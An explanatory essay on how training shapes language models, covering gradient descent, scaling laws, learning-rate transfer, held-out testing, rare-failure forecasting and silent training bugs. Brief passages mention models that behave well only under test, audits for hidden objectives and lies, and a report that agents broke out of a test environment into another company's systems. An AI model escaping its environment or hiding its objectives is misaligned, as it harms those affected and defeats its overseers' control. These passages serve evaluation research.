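# Working with machine learning systems without understanding how training shaped them, and where this matters for safety

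## What training does, and what it means to leave it unexamined

A machine learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training, an automatic process that adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs fit a set of examples or earn high scores. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are the best-known kind. Programmers write the training code and choose the examples, but nobody writes the rules the finished model uses to answer a question. Those rules result from a very long series of small adjustments, and most people who work with the model never look at how the rules formed.

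A black box is something people rely on without examining what happens inside it. The term usually describes a finished model, but it also fits the training process. People use, adapt, test and even build models while knowing little about their training dynamics, meaning how and why a model's parameters and behaviour change step by step during training. They can do plenty of useful work this way, but vouching for a model's safety also requires saying how it will behave in situations nobody has tried yet.

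### One step of training

The parameters of a model, or its weights, are the numbers that determine which output it produces for a given input. They start out random. To improve them, the training program needs a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are, and that number is the loss. The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves all the parameters at once, each in the direction that lowers the loss:

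new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small positive number that the developer picks.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*. The current value of *w* is 3, and the training example pairs the input 2 with the correct answer 10. The model outputs 6. With squared error as the loss, the loss is (6 − 10)² = 16, and its gradient with respect to *w* is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. Because the gradient is negative, increasing *w* slightly would lower the loss. At a learning rate of 0.05, the new value of *w* is 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8, the model outputs 7.6, and the loss drops to 5.76. At a learning rate of 0.3, the same step would move *w* to 7.8, past the ideal value of 5, and the loss would rise to 31.36.

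A language model does the same with billions of parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is about 1.39, and once an update has raised it to 0.30, the loss is about 1.20. Each update averages over a large batch of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. The version with 7 billion parameters was trained on batches of 4 million tokens, with a learning rate that rose to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps and later fell to a tenth of that. One pass through its 5.93 trillion training tokens takes well over a million updates.

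The update rule has no term for how the model will behave on other inputs, or for how it internally arrives at the right token. Standard software computes the gradient automatically. An engineer can therefore run a million updates correctly without knowing what any one of them changed in the model's behaviour.

### What the stages leave behind

A modern language model goes through several rounds of training, with different data and different measures of success. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developer published the whole sequence. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. A shorter midtraining stage followed, on 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and worked instructions. The model then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens that included long documents. *Priming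 Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that coding models such as GLM-5 and Composer 2 use hundreds of billions of tokens in midtraining. Much of that data consists of records of models working through tasks with tools, which are rare in ordinary pretraining text.

Post-training then shapes how the model responds to people. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with complete answers, still by predicting tokens. Olmo 3 also went through preference tuning, which uses pairs of a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts at a task, called rollouts. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, scores each one. The policy gradient, which is related to the update rule above, then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning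 model took about 47 days for pretraining, midtraining and training on long documents, and about nine days for post-training. They later continued the best RL run for another 21 days.

The data, rewards, code, logs and checkpoints that a run leaves behind make up its training record. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment of training. What the record holds differs by stage:

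- Pretraining leaves the text, the order in which the model saw it, and a curve of the loss over time. The first release in the Olmo series, which *OLMo* (2024) describes, included more than 500 checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps, and tools for looking up which data the model saw at each step.
- Supervised fine-tuning leaves a much smaller file of prompts and answers, which a person can sample and read. Preference tuning leaves the pairs.
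- RL leaves the prompts, the grader's code or instructions, and the rollouts with their scores. The model writes those rollouts during the run, so a developer who does not save them loses the very text that shaped the model.

A copy of the parameters is enough to run a model but may not be enough to resume its training. Common optimisers such as AdamW keep running averages of past gradients, and the next update depends on them. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) resumed an OLMo 2 run from the end of its first stage by loading the weights and the AdamW state, following the published configuration, and feeding in 576 data files in a fixed order. Few models are released with all of these materials.

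### Weights, record and theory

Leaving training unexamined can mean ignoring the finished weights, the training record, or the theory of optimisation. Interpretability researchers examine the weights to try to work out what the network computes. Examining the record means studying the history of one particular run, for example by searching the data for an odd phrase, looking at what the grader rewarded, or comparing two checkpoints.

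A theory of training is a general account that predicts what a training setup will produce before anyone runs it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI researchers to work towards one, and they name three abilities that would count as progress: predicting a property of a model from its training setup, redirecting a run that is heading towards a bad result, and designing a procedure that reliably produces a desired property. These abilities would be signs of a theory but could not replace one, since a curve fitted to past runs may forecast well without explaining anything. They say that researchers can routinely predict only the pretraining loss, using scaling laws, and that prediction is patchy for nearly everything that affects safety.

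It is possible to have one of these without the others. The Olmo 3 team had all the weights and the complete record, but they still tried four learning rates in parallel for supervised fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model because, they wrote, the theory for post-training, particularly RL, is "less developed". Someone who downloads an open-weight model can study its parameters for years without finding out which texts it was trained on.

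Naomi Saphra, who studies training dynamics, says in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that most interpretability researchers ask how a finished model works, while she asks why it works that way. Her "why" covers two questions. The first is why a particular model learned a particular behavior. The training record may answer that, for example if the fine-tuning file contains a batch of bad examples. The second is why examples of that kind produce that kind of behavior, which requires theory as well as logs. The record may be enough to repair a model, but predicting how the next one will behave requires at least a rough theory.

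### Who leaves what unexamined

| Who | Finished weights | Training record | What they go by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone using a model through an interface | Out of reach | Out of reach, apart from what the developer publishes | Outputs, and logs of their own use |
| Someone fine-tuning an open-weight model | In hand, seldom studied | Complete for their own run, fragmentary for the original model | Test scores before and after |
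| Outside evaluator | Usually out of reach | Usually out of reach, with a few recent exceptions | Test results, company documents, sometimes the model's written reasoning |
| Developer | In hand | In hand, as far as the run saved it and someone reads it | Loss curves, test scores, samples of rollouts |

A column for theory would read much the same in every row, since nobody has more than pieces of one.

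A company that builds a product on someone else's model keeps its own records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists prompts, serving logs and traces of the tools that the model called. The company can use these records to establish what the model did, but they contain no information about what its training rewarded.

Someone fine-tuning an open-weight model has the weights but often little information about how the model was pretrained. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosing information about pretraining. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 adequately disclosed the size of the training data, but only five explained how the developer had acquired it. None met the criteria for releasing training code, making the data replicable or breaking it down by domain. The average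 score was 5.19 out of 24. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive versions and rose in six. A release could fail a criterion despite disclosing some of the relevant information, so the scores slightly understate how much was disclosed. Fully open projects disclose more. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for instance, comes with its training data and a separate checkpoint for each stage of post-training.

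The position of outside evaluators changed during 2026. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported that they rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training. Its scheme of access levels has a separate category, "outside-the-box", for training data, source code, logs and documents. This separation is sensible, because an evaluator could have all of a model's weights and still know nothing about its training run. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes access to a model from information about it. Its scale for training data runs from a list of excluded topics to controlled searches of the datasets. It also counts time as a form of access, and notes that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with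 the 20 business days described as appropriate for most evaluations in the European Union's code of practice.

In October the AI company Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access that its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as employee-like. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to model architecture or customer data. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

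Developers can see more of a model's training than anyone else, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users and outside researchers often encounter behaviour that controlled testing misses. Developers also have records they haven't read, since nobody reads 5.9 trillion tokens of training data. A developer who tries four learning rates and keeps whichever model tests best is treating optimisation as a black box, even though all the evidence is available to them.

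### What would show that someone has to look further

Which of these people can do their work, including safety work, with what they already see? Someone who uses a model to summarise contracts can check the summaries against the contracts, and knowing the model's training history would add little. An evaluator who must judge whether a model behaves well when unobserved has a harder problem, because a model that behaves well only under test could produce the same transcripts as one that always behaves well. To show that someone cannot do their job with what they already see, we would need two models, or two training histories, that look the same to that person but differ in a way that matters for the job. Looking further would help only if the extra evidence could distinguish the two.

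In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to carry out a fixed audit task and measured how well they did as access to the audited model's layers, the number of queries, and computing capacity varied. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, queries and computing capacity mattered more than access, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to another input as the real one. For spotting lies by four large language models, most of the improvement came from access to the first hidden layer, and deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie absent from the detector's training data.

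So the need to look further depends on the task, and more access is not always better. The experiment is a limited guide here because two of its three tasks used small classifiers, and it varied access to the model's internals but not to the training record. Goyal and colleagues do mention that documentation and logs could be added. They also cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only an interface did not. That game did vary access to training data, but the winning team also had the weights, so the result alone cannot show which made the difference.

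When a model is tested also matters. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in the conclusion. But a test just before release still comes too late to prevent harm that a model does while its developer is building it.

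## Why trained models can be used and built without a theory of training

A full pretraining run costs too much to repeat, so developers have to choose the model's size, the amount of text and the learning rate before it starts. No theory of training supplies these numbers, but developers can estimate them by training small models. This works because some results of training change so regularly with scale that a few hundred small runs are a fair guide to a full one. Developers can then test the finished model without knowing how training shaped it.

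### A formula for the loss

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources that went into training it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known one to the final losses of more than 400 language models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on a limited amount of text. The form of the equation has some theoretical motivation, but a program finds the five constants by adjusting them until the formula matches the observed losses.

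Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and the amount of training text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so a bigger model leaves room for fewer tokens. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same computing budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and did better on a wide range of tasks.

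But the constants they published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a figure and found that the published formula did not fit them. The original team had rounded *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the third term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, because they had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. Even without the rounding, the original constants implied an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio the team had used for Chinchilla based on two other methods.

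With the corrected constants, the predicted losses are:

- Chinchilla: 1.8172 + 482.01/(70 × 10⁹)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974
- Gopher: 1.8172 + 482.01/(280 × 10⁹)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(300 × 10⁹)^0.3658 = 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 ≈ 2.000

This treats Gopher as part of the same family of models. Gopher's size helps it a little, but its shortage of text hurts it more. The original unrounded constants give 1.921 and 1.967, which changes the values but not the ranking.

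A difference of 0.026 in loss means that the (geometric) average probability of the correct next token is 13.9% for Chinchilla and 13.5% for Gopher. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher. The formula provides no way to convert a difference in loss into a difference in MMLU scores.

### How far the formula holds

The advice on dividing the compute budget has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original method in various ways and found its guidance robust. Predicting the loss of a much larger model is harder. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the formula only to the original Chinchilla runs that used less compute, leaving a 50-fold gap between those and the run that used the most. The formula had fit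 the full dataset well, but its predictions for the held-out runs were noticeably worse, and they got worse still as the gap widened.

Careful forecasts can do much better. The Marin Community, an open group that trains language models, registered a forecast for the largest model in its Delphi series before the result was known. According to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less computing than the run. All the Delphi models share one training recipe, which makes forecasting easier. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several methods on seven Delphi runs beyond the range of the fit. A plain Chinchilla formula missed by an average of 0.149 nats, the units of the losses above, and Marin's own forecast missed by 0.018. A general-purpose statistical predictor that corrected the Chinchilla formula's errors missed by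 0.009, though its error grew to 0.032 on the largest run.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) give a reason to be cautious about any single forecast. They fitted the formula in the usual way to four published sets of runs, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest training budget, the fits' estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of that spread comes from poor fitting, since the standard program missed the best achievable fit by 2% to 180%. Better fitting would not remove all of it. On an artificial dataset, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

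These factors matter less than they seem to for someone who only wants to know the loss. The curve is nearly flat at large scale, so a small disagreement about loss becomes a large one about computing. Near Chinchilla's size, the corrected formula implies that reducing the loss by 2% takes about five times the computing budget. A developer deciding whether to buy the extra machines does need to know how much computing a given loss requires, which is harder to estimate.

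The choice of formula also matters, particularly when data are sparse. *Skaling* (2026) tested an alternative to the Chinchilla formula on a published set of runs. When both were fitted to an L-shaped subset of the runs, the alternative had about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's error in the farthest extrapolation, but the two performed about equally well when fitted to the full set.

Li and Maddison instead derived their predictions from a simplified picture of training, in which gradient descent moves down a bowl-shaped loss surface while random noise pushes it around. The noise shrinks as batches grow. Their model extrapolated better than the Chinchilla formula across up to a 1,000-fold increase in computing, and it also covers changes in batch size, which the Chinchilla formula leaves out. Although the language models they tested had at most 2 billion parameters, the result is an example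 of a partial theory of training predicting better than a fitted curve.

### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

The best learning rate usually changes as a model grows, and trying several on the full-sized model is expensive. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed maximal update parametrisation, or μP, a set of rules for adjusting the initial weights and learning rates so that the best setting stays the same as the model gets wider, meaning that its layers have more units.

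Each unit adds up signals from all the units in the layer below. At the start of training the weights are random, so many of the signals cancel, and the typical size of the sum grows only with the square root of the width. A training step moves all the weights in a coordinated direction, so the changes add up instead of cancelling, and their effect on the sum grows in proportion to the width. If a layer becomes four times as wide and the learning rate stays the same, one step changes each unit's output about four times as much, which can make training unstable.

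For optimisers such as Adam, which move each weight by roughly the learning rate whatever the size of its gradient, the fix is to divide the hidden layers' learning rate by the factor by which the width increases. A rate of 0.004 at width 1,000 becomes 0.001 at width 4,000. Input and output layers follow different rules. Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results for its size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as the pretraining.

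The μP rules came from mathematical analysis of very wide networks, but engineers can apply them without knowing that theory. The theory deals with the size of updates and doesn't explain what they teach the model. Li and Maddison also point out that it is often unclear how such rules interact when developers combine several of them.

### Why held-out tests work

A held-out test uses examples that were not used in training. If they are drawn at random from the same source as the inputs the model will receive in use, the test can estimate how often the model will be wrong. If a model gets 500 of 10,000 such examples wrong, its error rate is about 5%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.4 percentage points. You can calculate this without knowing anything about the network or how it was trained, which is why a company can responsibly deploy an invoice-sorting system that none of its staff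 understand.

The guarantee depends on how the test inputs were sampled. It no longer holds if developers pick the model that scores best on the test and report that same score, or if the model is used on inputs unlike those in the test, where models with equal scores can behave differently. It also covers only average performance. For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models to track performance gaps between different kinds of test text, because clean trends on combined test sets can hide how unevenly a model performs across kinds of text.

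Testing can also miss rare failures, even when the sampling is perfect. If a model answers 1,000 random queries without failing, its true failure rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 failures over a million queries.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn more about rare failures from a small test. A language model picks its output partly at random, so a query it refuses on the first try may get a harmful answer on the hundredth. They call the chance of a harmful answer on any one try the query's elicitation probability. Testers can measure it even when every answer in the test was harmless, and use it to identify the queries most likely to produce a failure.

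Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests how the highest of these probabilities should rise as queries accumulate. If *p* is the elicitation probability of the riskiest query, then −ln *p* should shrink by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. With invented figures:

| Number of queries | −ln *p* | Riskiest query's elicitation probability |
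|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 12.9% |

In practice, the method applies a transformation that turns this pattern into a straight line, then fits a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

The main experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, and used small samples to forecast the risk from larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the settings for the riskiest query, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries. Underestimates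 matter because they give developers false confidence. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model's choices there may differ from what it does in open-ended work.

Even a rough forecast, with a margin of a factor of ten, is useful for a failure nobody has yet seen. The larger weakness is the assumption that test queries and real queries come from the same source, because people trying to misuse a model change their approach when it refuses. The experiments also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while a popular model receives billions of queries. Estimating the probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a more efficient estimate for each query and then makes the same kind of forecast. With either method, the forecast applies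 to one finished model, and the developer has to repeat the work after further training.

### Alchemy or engineering

In a speech at the NIPS machine learning conference in December 2017, Ali Rahimi, then at Google, argued that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting a prize for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. He granted that alchemists had made real advances in metallurgy and glassmaking while believing false things about matter. He thought working this way was good enough for photo-sharing services but not for systems that affect health care and public debate. He and Recht gave the example of a team whose error rate jumped from under 25% to nearly 100% after someone changed how a software library rounded numbers. The record of code changes was enough to find the cause, but nobody had a theory to explain why training was so fragile.

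Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, replied that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers have usually built things before anyone could explain them, citing the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, since researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than a decade, partly because other methods had tidier theory. Both men wanted more understanding, but they disagreed about whether a field should hold back methods that work until it has some.

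Biderman and colleagues use "engineering sufficiency" for a later form of LeCun's position, which holds that experiments, benchmarks and repairs after the fact are enough as long as systems keep improving. They accept that this approach works, but object that it gives no warning of failures and that a repair made in one setting may not carry over to another. They cite Google Photos, which labelled Black users as apes. After years of trying to fix this, Google switched off the recognition of primates altogether. That repair left the cause in place, but the example does not show that only a theory could have found the cause, since a close look at the training images might have been enough.

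Their three tests (predict, intervene, design) measure more exactly how much the field understands. Loss forecasts pass the first test. On the second, they report that checkpoints from partway through a run predict what the final model will memorise better than small finished models do, so a developer could in principle remove sensitive text in time. The forecasts are not yet good enough to identify specific passages. The third test is further from being met. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they actually work in it. Training on images with exactly those proportions does not produce that result, and no known method does.

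### Steam engines, aeroplanes and drugs

LeCun's history is right about the order of events. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot analysed heat engines in 1824. Mine engineers in Cornwall roughly tripled the work they got from a bushel of coal between the 1810s and the 1840s. They had hardly any theory, but they kept good records and regularly published how much coal their engines burned. Thermodynamics later showed that an engine with steam at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C can turn at most 26% of the heat into work, whatever its design, so inventors could stop hoping that some other fluid would get round the limit. Boilers still exploded, and better materials, inspections and safety codes did more to stop that than thermodynamics did.

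Early flight fits Biderman and colleagues' argument better. They describe how the first designers adjusted wings by trial and error until the Wright brothers measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel, and how a full theory came only later. Theory did help to end flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the passing air until it tears off a wing or tail. An aircraft can be steady at every speed a pilot has tried and break up at a slightly higher one. In 1935 Theodore Theodorsen published a theory that let engineers calculate the speed at which flutter would begin, before anyone flew that fast.

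People can use drugs without knowing how they work, but that knowledge sometimes matters for safety. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and John Vane worked out its main mechanism in 1971. Patients could benefit before then because trials can show that a drug works without showing how. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before doctors' case reports led to its withdrawal in 1961. Researchers did not identify the protein responsible until 2010, so regulators did not need to know the mechanism in order to act. But knowing it helped explain why mice and rats are largely resistant to the defects, and therefore misleading animals in which to test for them.

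So all three fields made a lot of progress through practice, and record-keeping and inspection dealt with many of the worst failures. Theory was hardest to replace when failures occurred just outside the tested conditions, or when the tests didn't resemble real use closely enough. Many of the failures that worry AI safety researchers are of this kind.

### Where prediction stops

Researchers are beginning to forecast more than loss. Marin Community first predicts the loss, then uses it to forecast scores on MMLU and on tests of programming and mathematics. Nobody can yet do this for most behaviour that matters to safety.

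Loss is so predictable partly because it averages over an enormous number of tokens. Biderman and colleagues cite work showing that a smooth average curve can hide sudden gains in particular skills, and a dangerous behaviour may affect the average even less. If a model learns something that lowers its loss by 5 nats on one token in a million, its average loss falls by 0.000005. A forecast as accurate as Delphi's, with an error of 0.2%, would be off by 0.004 on a loss of 2, which is 800 times as much. The formula also describes only pretraining, so it can't be used to predict which behaviours reinforcement learning will strengthen later.

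## Debugging training runs that fail without an error message

A loss forecast, or a learning rate carried over from a small model, is useful only if the training code does what its developer intended. Mistakes in ordinary software often cause a crash or an obviously wrong answer, but a training run with a mistake in it usually finishes, and the model usually works, though less well than it should. This happens because gradient descent lowers whatever loss the code computes on whatever data it supplies, and the parameters can adjust to compensate for many mistakes.

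The one-parameter model described earlier multiplies its input by *w* and should turn 2 into 10. Suppose a bug doubles every input to the model. Training then sets *w* to 2.5 instead of 5, and the loss still falls to zero. The model also gets a perfect score on a test that uses the same faulty code. The error appears only when someone builds a product with correct input code and the model turns 2 into 5. *cnn debugging*, a set of lab slides from the Czech Technical University in Prague, lists wrong preprocessing among the common problems with running a trained model.

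### Karpathy's two essays

Andrej Karpathy taught a deep learning course at Stanford in which students had to write the gradient calculation by hand. Some complained because standard software does it automatically. In his 2016 essay *Yes you should understand backprop*, he replied that backpropagation (the procedure that computes the gradient) is a leaky abstraction, meaning that people can't use it safely without knowing some of the details it hides.

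The software returns a correct gradient, but that gradient may be useless. One example comes from public code for deep Q-learning, an RL method. To stop large errors from causing large updates, the programmer capped the error at 1. An error of 5 then counted as 1, and a small change in the parameters left it at 1, so its gradient was zero. The largest errors therefore had no effect on the parameters, but the program still ran normally.

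Karpathy's *A recipe for training neural networks* (2019) describes a program that mirrors some of its training images, a common way to get more varied data, but doesn't swap the labels for left and right. The network can still do surprisingly well because it can learn to detect mirrored images, perhaps from backwards lettering, and reverse its answer. Images without such clues give it conflicting labels. Karpathy warns more generally that a misconfigured network will usually train but "silently work a bit worse".

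A LessWrong post, *neural networks as non leaky mathematical abstraction*, takes the opposite view, that people can use the building blocks of neural networks without understanding how they work inside. This view is fair for people who combine standard parts with settings that others have tested. Karpathy's warning applies mainly to people who write or change the training code.

### What the standard checks catch

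The quickest check is to look at the loss before the first update. A language model with sensible random weights gives every token about the same probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 1/50,000, so the loss should start near ln(50,000) ≈ 10.8. If it starts at 15, the initial weights probably make the model assign high probability to random tokens. If it starts at 5.4, half the positions may be padding (filler that makes the texts in a batch equally long), which adds nothing to the total loss but still counts in the average. A loss of 173 would suggest that the code added up the losses from 16 batches without dividing by 16. This check doesn't work for fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model, but developers can instead compare the starting loss with the original model's loss on the same text.

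Another check is to train on a single small batch. A network with enough parameters can memorise a handful of examples, so the loss on them should fall almost to zero. If it doesn't, something is blocking learning, such as frozen parameters, an update with the wrong sign, or inputs that never reach the model. But a network can memorise wrong labels too, so this check would miss Karpathy's mirrored images. To catch those, someone has to look at the images and labels exactly as they enter the network. In RL, the equivalent is to look at exactly what the grader receives. Some developers have found out late that their grader was also scoring reasoning they had not meant to grade.

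People who write their own gradient code can test it numerically, as students do in Rudzicz's university course module *M31*. In its one-parameter example, the loss is 15.984 at *w* = 3.001 and 16.016 at *w* = 2.999. Dividing the change in loss, −0.032, by the change in *w*, 0.002, gives −16, which matches the gradient from the formula at *w* = 3. This test catches errors in the derivative, but it doesn't check whether the loss function itself is correct.

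A program generates its random choices, including the initial weights and the order of the data, from a number called the seed. If the seed is fixed, two runs of the same code should match closely, so any larger difference after a code change probably comes from that change. But before claiming that a method works, a developer needs runs with several seeds, because one run may have been lucky. In an ablation, the developer removes or replaces one component and trains again. If the model does just as well, that component wasn't responsible for the result.

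Debugging a run that fails without an error message requires a record of the run and some idea of what that record should contain, such as a starting loss of 10.8, but not a full theory of training.

### An average of averages

A large batch may need more memory than a machine has. With gradient accumulation, the program processes several smaller batches in turn, adds up their gradients, and only then updates the parameters. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* gives an example that replaces one batch of 32 with four batches of 8. The result should be the same, apart from tiny rounding errors.

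When accumulating gradients over several small batches, many common libraries averaged the batches' mean losses, even when the batches had different numbers of tokens. Suppose one small batch contains 10 tokens with a mean loss of 3, and another contains 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1. Averaging the two means gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2.0, but the correct loss per token is (10 × 3 + 90 × 1)/100 = 1.2. The gradient is wrong in the same way, because each token in the short batch gets nine times the weight of a token in the long one. If a developer fine-tunes on refusals of 10 tokens and helpful answers of 90, with one text per small batch, the refusals count for far more than the developer intended.

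*Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), from the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, describes a discrepancy in which splitting the same batch into more smaller batches raised the loss. One user noticed it in 2021, and another, Benjamin Marie, rediscovered it in October 2024. Unsloth's team saw the same effect when they kept the total batch at 16 texts and varied the number of smaller batches. More precise arithmetic had not helped, which counted against the popular theory that rounding was the cause. When the team removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, so the division had to be the cause.

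The error can also lower the loss. If the two losses in the example are swapped, the faulty average is still 2.0 but the correct one is 2.8. The error may have raised the loss in Unsloth's runs because the tokens in a short text have less context before them and are harder to predict.

According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), the company's training program had relied on a default loss function that averaged over each small batch separately. The new code adds up the losses and divides by the total number of tokens in all the batches. The company shipped a fix within a day of hearing about the problem.

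The fault had lasted for years because every affected run looked healthy. The model could not learn to compensate for it, as it can for mirrored images, because the code was minimising a slightly different loss from the one its users intended. Unsloth found that gradient accumulation moved the fine-tuned weights measurably away from those of full-batch training, and that the fix reduced the distance by more than a factor of ten. This does not show whether the finished models gave worse answers. Loss curves were enough to find the bug only because simple algebra implied that the curves for gradient accumulation and full-batch training should match.

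### When the sampler and the trainer give different probabilities

RL involves generating rollouts and computing updates from them. Most developers use a separate program for each, because software such as vLLM generates text much faster than training software does. Both programs load the same weights, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) explains that they can still assign different probabilities to the same token, because they carry out the calculation differently. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

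This matters because the policy gradient assumes that the rollouts came from the very model it is updating. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ratios:

mismatch ratio = trainer's probability with the old weights / sampler's probability with the old weights

update ratio = trainer's probability with the new weights / trainer's probability with the old weights

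Suppose the sampler chose a token with probability 0.50, and the trainer, using the same weights, gives it 0.48. The mismatch ratio is 0.48/0.50 = 0.96. If an update then raises the trainer's probability to 0.54, the update ratio is 0.54/0.48 = 1.125. Standard RL methods limit the effect of the update ratio, but many leave out the mismatch ratio, which amounts to assuming it is 1.

A 4% gap on one token is harmless, but small gaps add up over a long rollout. If the two log-probabilities differ by about 0.01 per token, in random directions, the typical gap in total log-probability over 10,000 tokens is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The two programs' probabilities for the whole rollout then differ by a factor of about 2.7. Training may go well for a long time and then collapse, and a developer who hasn't logged both sets of probabilities could easily blame the data or the reward.

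One remedy is to multiply each token's contribution to the update by its mismatch ratio, so that tokens the sampler chose too often count for less. Developers usually cap the ratio because a rare token with a very large ratio can dominate the update. The correction is incomplete because it adjusts for the probability of each token given the text before it, but not for the probability of that earlier text.

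Other remedies reduce the gap itself. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several from 2025, including arithmetic that gives the same result for any batch size, and training in the FP16 number format, which rounds less coarsely than the more common BF16. It treats the rounding gap as roughly constant during training, and the gap between old and new weights as growing with the updates. It also describes a theoretical account by Marek and Ryabinin, in which the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero over the tokens the sampler might have chosen, provided the two programs agree. Any disagreement makes that average nonzero, which pushes the model in a direction unrelated to which token was better. Marek and Ryabinin correct for this by subtracting the average.

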